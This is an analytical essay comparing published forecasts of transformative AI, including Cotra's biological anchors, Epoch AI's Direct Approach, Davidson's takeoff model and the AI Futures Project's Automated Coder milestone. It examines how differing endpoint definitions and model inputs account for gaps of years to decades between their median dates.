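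On the first point, he was too cautious about at least one measure. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, more than seven months ahead of the trend he cited. His 6% also predates the AI Futures Project's November update, in which its forecasters gave TED-AI, a roughly similar milestone, at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

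Cotra's 5% for TED-AI by the end of 2026 is very close to Greenblatt's 6% for powerful AI a few months later, but the two estimates aren't fully independent. She had already written in the comments on Habryka's dialogue that she deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and people like him, because they knew the arguments as well as she did and had more experience using the newest systems.

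## Putting the four endpoints on one target

Greenblatt and Cotra could compare their probabilities because they were forecasting nearly the same event. The four compute-based forecasts are harder to compare because they differ in almost everything that defines an endpoint. For superhuman coding, the table uses the Automated Coder (AC) because Lifland forecast dates for both it and a broader milestone.

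| | Transformative model (Cotra, 2020) | Expert-like text (Epoch AI, 2023) | Full cognitive automation (Davidson, 2023) | Automated Coder (AI Futures Project, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Enough remote work to make the economy grow ten times faster | Writing scientific papers | Everything people do by thinking, weighted by its value in 2020 | Coding at a leading AI company |
| Skill level | Roughly a human remote worker | Expert | Human professional | The company's existing coders |
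| How one would judge success | No test for a given model | An expert needs to read about 21,000 tokens (median estimate) to be 90% sure that a model wrote them | Firms could profitably adopt the AI within a year | The company works as fast with the AI as with human coders and no AI |
| Event dated | A developer can afford the training run | Effective compute passes the requirement | AI could do the tasks, and there is enough computing power to run it in every worker's place | An AI that meets the test exists |
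| Conditions | Trends continue, with no bottlenecks such as regulation | The scaling law holds far beyond its data | Nobody makes an unusually large effort to slow down | Unclear at the time; since August 2026, development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Statistic quoted | Model median of 2052, rounded to 2050 | Model median, 2029 | One run with chosen settings, 2040 | Lifland's own median, mid-2032 |

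GATE's endpoint is the same as Davidson's, except that it nominally adds physical work. Cotra and Epoch AI come closest to dating the same kind of event, the moment when compute passes a threshold, but they base that threshold on very different tasks.

### What expert-like text implies

Some endpoints can't happen without others. If full cognitive automation requires an AI that can code, then anyone who forecasts both should give the coding AI at least as high a probability by any given year, and so date it no later. Implications like this are the only way to order the endpoints without relying on a forecast.

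Text that experts can't tell from their own would imply full cognitive automation if writing it took every skill that cognitive work requires. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett accepts that research also involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data. He treats all of this as one step, because papers that judges find high quality and free of fraud presumably come from a process that does these other tasks properly.

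As a result, the endpoint requires more than the calculation behind it covers. A scaling law for text measures only how well a model predicts words, so we can't use it to estimate how much compute would produce a model that also runs the experiments.

Papers are also only one kind of cognitive work. Barnett and Besiroglu say that each task needs its own value of k-performance, the amount of output a judge must see to recognise the model, and that for many tasks forecasters must rely on intuition. A forecast of full cognitive automation would need the value for the hardest task. Suppose some kind of work, such as running a large lawsuit, requires a model to stay consistent over 210,000 tokens, ten times Epoch AI's median for papers. On the Direct Approach's formula, this takes about three million times as much compute, or about 40,000 times after Epoch AI's 5/7 adjustment. If compute grows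 by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, roughly the pace that Epoch AI's 2029 median implies, a model that could run the lawsuit would arrive four years after one that could write the papers. At half an order of magnitude a year, it would arrive nine years after.

Davidson also requires enough computing power to run the AI in place of every worker, and the text endpoint has no such condition. The central model in the Direct Approach, before the adjustment, has about 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters. Generating a token takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a third of the compute needed to train on one. If a developer trained the model in four months, the same computers could then run about 75 billion copies at ten tokens a second, far more than the human labour force. But part of the effective compute would come from better algorithms. If these supplied a factor of a thousand and did not reduce the compute needed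 to run the model, there would be 75 million copies, or one for every forty workers.

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post, argued that people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token, so it's unclear why a particular level of prediction error should mark human-level reasoning. The objection doesn't quite apply to the Direct Approach, which depends on whether a judge can recognise the model and never compares its error with a person's. But it does show how indirect the link between prediction error and reasoning is.

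Full cognitive automation comes closer to implying human-indistinguishable text than the reverse, but the implication still isn't strict. AI that could do all cognitive work could write papers of professional quality, but Davidson's definition doesn't require those papers to pass as human.

### From cognitive work to tenfold growth

Full cognitive automation would make the world much richer. Whether it would make growth ten times faster depends on how quickly the gains arrive and on what happens to physical work.

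Barnett notes that people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely remotely, and that these jobs account for a disproportionate share of output. He thinks automating purely intellectual tasks would plausibly make output grow many times faster. Davidson's wild guess was that unlimited AI, without additional machines or buildings, would raise the level of output about sixfold.

A sixfold rise is a change in the level of output, while Cotra's definition concerns its growth rate. If the economy takes six and a half years to become six times larger, it grows by about 32% a year, which is Cotra's threshold. If firms take twenty years to achieve the same rise, growth averages a little over 9% a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but far below the threshold. After the rise, growth drops back unless something else sustains it.

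The gain could also be much smaller than sixfold. Suppose that output always needs remote and physical work in fixed proportions, that AI does the 40% of jobs that are remote at no cost, and that everyone who did them moves to physical work. The physical workforce then grows from 60% to 100% of workers, so output can rise by only two-thirds, or about 11% a year over five years. Fixed proportions are a harsh assumption, since people can often use extra thinking to save physical effort, for example by planning a building site better. Counting jobs also understates the value of remote work when remote jobs pay more. Still, the gap between a two-thirds gain and a sixfold gain shows how much the answer depends on physical work.

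The case for sustained fast growth rests on an old idea in growth economics. If a country doubles its workers, tools and buildings, its output should roughly double even without new ideas. Twice as many workers also have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so output more than doubles. On this account, growth accelerated for most of history because richer societies had more people, who had more ideas. The process stalled around the middle of the twentieth century, when people in rich countries began having fewer children. AI workers could restart it, because building chips takes much less time than raising children.

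The argument depends on AI that can replace labour in general. If AI replaces only cognitive labour, someone still has to build robots or find workers for the physical part of each additional unit of output. Barnett expects the acceleration to continue until physical bottlenecks stop it, perhaps only once growth is extremely fast by current standards. But he also cites roboticists who think skills learned in simulation transfer poorly to the real world, and he says few people have tried to measure how poorly.

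Full cognitive automation leads to tenfold growth only if firms adopt it within a few years and physical capacity also expands quickly. Tenfold growth doesn't strictly require full cognitive automation. Davidson's median simulation reached the necessary growth rate about two years before AI could do every cognitive task, though he thinks his model's growth figures are too high.

### From coding to everything else

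The definition of an AC implies very little about the rest of the economy. Suppose a leading AI company employs 1,000 coders and pays each $1 million a year. Their work is worth $1 billion, or 0.002% of the roughly $50 trillion that Davidson's measure assigns to all labour. The same AI could presumably code for other companies, but software is only one part of cognitive work.

An AC may be able to do more than its definition requires. To replace a company's whole coding staff, an AI has to plan, keep track of a project for weeks or months and notice its own mistakes, and these skills are useful in most office jobs. Barnett argues that what large language models learn in general training carries over well between language tasks, since GPT-4 got some of the best results of its time on many tasks with very little specialised training. If this holds for an AC, it might need only modest further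 training to do other remote work.

Barnett's essay also contains the counterargument. He expects a shortage of suitable data to delay the automation of particular tasks, even if text is plentiful overall, because some essential jobs require scarce, high-quality examples. Programming has vast amounts of public code and an immediate test of whether a program runs. Hospital treatment decisions have less data, and their results may take years to appear. An AC could speed up the search for algorithms that learn from fewer examples, as the AI Futures Project expects, but this argument assumes that an AC would speed up research. An AC directly implies only cheaper coding and some acceleration of AI research.

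### Whether the endpoints have an order

AC should arrive no later than Davidson's endpoint, and this ordering is fairly secure. An AI that could do every cognitive task as well as the professionals who now do it, with enough copies to replace them all, could also replace the coders at an AI company. Coders at leading companies are unusually good, so an AI at the level of an average professional might narrowly miss the AC test, but a forecast that put AC much later than Davidson's endpoint would be hard to justify.

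Expert-like text could arrive before AC if imitating scientists' prose turns out to be easier than maintaining a company's software. It could also arrive long after full automation, or never, if developers find ways to do science that don't involve writing as people do. Tenfold growth will probably come last, because adoption and physical work take time, but Davidson's simulations show that this isn't certain.

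Cotra's 2050 complicates the order further, because it marks an affordable training run and could precede the growth itself by several years.

The published dates are 2029 for text, 2032 for AC, 2040 for full automation and 2050 for a transformative model. Each date comes from a different person's assumptions, so their order doesn't show that each event leads to the next. If all the assumptions came from one person, the dates would fall much closer together or in a different order.

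### Splitting eight years between Lifland and Davidson

In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was about 2032. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for full cognitive automation. AC is the easier target, which should account for some of the eight-year gap.

Lifland also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), with a median of about 2035. If we treat TED-AI as the same target as full cognitive automation, the disagreement shrinks from eight years to five, so the difference in targets accounts for three-eighths of it.

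The inputs Davidson chose in 2023, such as how fast compute and algorithms improve, appear to more than explain the remaining five years. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Taking 2030 as the middle of that range moves his date ten years earlier, to five years before Lifland's. The original eight-year gap is therefore three years from the different targets plus ten years from old data, minus the five years by which Davidson's updated date precedes Lifland's.

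The same calculation for Kokotajlo uses his smaller gap between the milestones. His medians were late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI, which round to the start of 2030 and the start of 2031. The table shows how many years the date from Davidson's model falls after each man's date. A negative number means Davidson's model gives the earlier date.

| Step | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
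| Published dates | 8 | 10 |
| Match the target first | 5 | 9 |
| Then use newer data | −5 | −1 |
| Use newer data first | −2 | 0 |
| Then match the target | −5 | −1 |

Matching the targets can seem to explain the disagreement or to cause it, depending on whether one does it before or after updating the data. Matching them first brings Lifland three years closer to Davidson, while matching them after the data update pushes the two three years further apart. For Kokotajlo, newer data alone remove the whole gap, and matching the targets then opens a small one.

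The answer also depends on whose estimate of the gap between AC and TED-AI one uses. Davidson never dated AC, so he has no estimate of his own.

| Source of the gap between AC and TED-AI | Length | Share of the eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | about 1 year | an eighth |
| Lifland's medians | about 3 years | three-eighths |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters | 5 to 6 years | about two-thirds |

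All these figures depend on several assumptions:

- TED-AI and full cognitive automation are the same target. In fact TED-AI demands the skill of top experts, which is harder than Davidson's professional standard. But it covers only 95% of remote jobs and doesn't need enough computing power to replace everyone at once, which is easier. Nobody has measured which difference is larger.
- The dates are comparable statistics. Davidson's 2040 is a single run, and the median of his simulations was 2043. Using 2043 makes the original gap eleven years and cuts the target's share to about a quarter.
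- Newer data give 2030. If they give 2027, Davidson's model ends up eight years ahead of Lifland, and if they give 2033, two years ahead.
- Lifland's dates are round numbers. He put his AC median at 2032.5, which is two and a half years before January 2035.
- Deliberate slowdowns affect both forecasts equally, although in January 2026 the AI Futures Project hadn't yet settled whether its forecasts allowed for them.
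- The gap between the milestones is the same number of years whatever the inputs.

Lifland is also very uncertain about when AC will arrive. He gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. An eight-year difference between medians is small compared with that range of almost sixty years.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The last assumption in the list is the weakest. A harder target adds more years to a forecast when compute grows slowly than when it grows fast, so the number of years added can't be fixed.

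A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* produced figures that show the size of the effect. The commenter put two of Barnett's compute requirements into Davidson's model, then doubled the model's "software returns", which set how much software improves with each doubling of research effort. The commenter thought the higher value fitted the data on algorithms better.

| Compute requirement | Software returns of 1.25 | Software returns of 2.5 |
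|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2044 | 2033 |

These dates are rough because the commenter was adjusting preset scenarios by hand. Suppose one forecaster has an easy target that needs 10³⁰ FLOP, uses the higher software returns and gets 2027. Another has a hard target that needs 10³⁵ FLOP, uses the lower returns and gets 2044, 17 years later.

If the first forecaster adopts only the harder target, her date moves to 2033, so the target accounts for six years of the gap and software for the other eleven. If she adopts the lower software returns first, her date moves to 2029, so software accounts for two years and the target for fifteen. The target's share is 35% in one order and 88% in the other. Both are correct. They differ because the target and the software returns interact, and the years that come from the interaction are counted under whichever change is made second.

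Averaging the two orders would attribute about ten and a half of the 17 years to the target. This is a reasonable convention, but it requires all four dates in the table. Lifland and Davidson have published only some of theirs, so their example needs a borrowed gap.

Sometimes a difference in target hides part of the disagreement between two forecasts. Davidson thought full cognitive automation was harder than Cotra's transformative AI (TAI), so he added an order of magnitude to her compute requirements. His simulations still gave 2043, nine years earlier than her 2052. At half an order of magnitude a year, removing the extra requirement would bring his date to about 2041 and widen the gap to eleven years.

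### Two forecasts with the same definition

Two of the forecasts name the same target but have medians 23 years apart, which suggests that definitions are not the main source of disagreement. Cotra's biological anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach both date AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, with medians of 2052 and 2029. Epoch AI described its model as most similar to Cotra's.

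Cotra's method and the Direct Approach use different proxies for the same target, which explains part of the gap between them. In Davidson's comparison table, Cotra's 2050 date corresponds to about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The Direct Approach's central requirement is about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Three years of algorithmic progress would multiply that by about 2 at Cotra's rate of 30% a year, or by 27 if efficiency tripled every year. The equivalent requirement with 2020 algorithms is therefore between 2 × 10³² and 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

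Davidson's table gives dates from 2041 to 2044 for requirements of that size under Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices. Replacing her proxy with Epoch AI's therefore moves her forecast six to nine years earlier. The other 12 to 15 years of the gap between the two forecasts come from the models' different growth rates for effective compute.

Reversing the order again changes the split. Epoch AI's interactive model can use the biological anchors' requirements instead of its own. At the pace implied by the model's 2029 median, Cotra's larger requirement would delay the date by only two or three years, and by somewhat more once spending nears its cap and growth slows.

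The difference between Epoch AI's and Cotra's compute requirements comes mainly from Epoch AI's guess about how much easier TAI is than imitating scientists. Before Epoch AI applied its 5/7 adjustment for this, its central requirement was about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, equivalent to between 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is within a factor of ten of Cotra's figure, although Cotra's method starts from the size of the brain and Epoch AI's from the length of a scientific paper. Both figures are centres of very wide ranges, so the agreement may be luck.

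Barnett's own comparison with Cotra emphasises method. He writes that Cotra considered extrapolating directly from the performance of existing models but dropped the idea because it was unclear which measure of performance to use. He thought training loss could serve as that measure. He also objected that her distribution of compute requirements spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she used single estimates for progress in algorithms and hardware instead of modelling her uncertainty. The commenter who ran Davidson's model replied that the "useful core" of both methods was the same breakdown into hardware prices, spending, algorithms and a compute requirement.

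Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* also divides each forecast into the compute that TAI needs and the time developers take to obtain it. It compares Cotra's 2052 with 2033, an earlier median for the Direct Approach, and treats the 19-year difference as surprisingly small for such different methods. A separate Convergence Analysis post called the Direct Approach's median "just two decades earlier" than Cotra's, and a reader objected to "just". The reply was that the range of possible timelines is vast, and that reasonable changes to the Direct Approach's untested inputs moved its median by decades.

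That defence is right that the gap means little, but the same reasoning makes the agreement less meaningful too. If the inputs can move a median by decades, two medians can easily land near each other by chance. Convergence Analysis cites a similar exercise by Scott Alexander, who put pessimistic assumptions about spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and still got medians between 2030 and 2070 for four of her six anchors. That forty-year range is narrow compared with the centuries that some experts consider possible, but wide for a government that has to decide whether to act this decade.

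### Epoch AI's 2023 review

Epoch AI's 2023 literature review is the most systematic comparison of such forecasts. It covers five explicit models and five judgements by individuals or groups, and converts each to the same set of dates and probabilities. Epoch warns that the aggregated dates need "an extra pinch of salt" because the forecasts define TAI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently, but it doesn't estimate by how many years these differences shift the dates.

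| Forecast | What it rests on | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Compute, compared with the brain and evolution | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | When people could scan a brain and simulate it on a computer | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | How long AI researchers have tried without success | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | How often the economy has moved to a new mode of growth | after 2100 |
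| Insights-based model | The rate of important discoveries in AI | after 3000 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Forecasters' judgement | 2039 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Her own judgement | 2040 |
| Samotsvety | Forecasters' judgement | 2043 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Researchers' judgement | 2059 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | His own judgement | 2060 |

Definitions can't account for most of this spread. The models that extrapolate inputs such as compute give dates this century, and the models that rely on historical base rates give dates after 2100. Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats each year or each researcher's work as a trial that has so far failed to produce advanced AI. Its median is more than half a century later than the median of his takeoff model. The two targets aren't identical, but the main difference is that the takeoff model uses a lot of information about how AI works, while the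 semi-informative priors model uses almost none.

The target does matter for the brain emulation entry, because a working simulation of a human brain would probably transform the economy if it were cheap enough, but developers could reach TAI without one. The review suggests treating 2064 as something like an upper bound on when TAI arrives, in case machine learning fails or progresses very slowly. It adds that the bound is loose because the two fields affect each other.

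Epoch AI's staff also weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted each one. One person gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and semi-informative priors 8%, while another gave them 42% and 50%. The combined median was 2089 for the explicit models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts. The review says it is unclear whether the judgement-based forecasters gave little weight to the explicit models' methods, or found a model like Cotra's plausible but used different inputs. Without knowing which, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from different targets and how much from different inputs.

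### Whether definitions cause the dispute or hide it

Differing definitions plausibly cause much of the dispute. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes PricewaterhouseCoopers, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the White House saying that AI is transforming or will transform society, without indicating how much change they mean. Convergence Analysis points out that people who forecast AI doing every human task should expect it later than people who forecast 90% of tasks, and that many forecasts don't specify whether the date is for developing a system or for using it. It suspects that some researchers in the AI Impacts surveys took "full automation of labour" to mean automation that had actually happened, although the surveyors told them to consider only what was feasible. If so, their reading of "automation" accounts for part of the gap of more than sixty years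 in the survey forecasts.

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with milestones such as AC and TED-AI. These more specific terms help show that three years of the difference between Lifland's and Davidson's forecasts comes from their different targets, and the rest from something else.

However, people who answer the same question still disagree by decades. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a slightly odd criterion, asking every participant when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists.

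| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Interpolating linearly between these probabilities gives a 50% date of about 2055 for the experts and about 2077 for the superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead. The 22-year gap between the groups does not come from a difference in what they were asked.

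Older surveys of AI researchers suggest the same thing. A 2018 survey gave a median of 2068 for AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, and a 2019 survey gave 2060 for 90% of economically relevant tasks. In 2023, researchers gave 2047 for every task. That is the hardest of the three endpoints, so its date should have been the latest if only the definitions had changed. The surveys reached different researchers, which could explain some of the difference, but AI progress between 2019 and 2023 was also much faster than most people expected.

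Convergence Analysis treats most of these milestones as interchangeable, because it thinks that an AI meeting any of them would transform society or show that such an AI was very near. This is itself a forecast of how quickly one milestone would follow another. Someone who expects an automated coder (AC) to set off an intelligence explosion can date AC, TED-AI and superintelligence within a year or two of each other, so the choice of target hardly affects her date. Someone who expects each step to wait for new data, chips and robots will put decades between them. Kokotajlo's one-year gap between AC and TED-AI and Lifland's three-year gap reflect how fast they expect AI research to go once machines do the coding. Treating those gaps as differences in definition would misclassify one of the main disagreements in the field.
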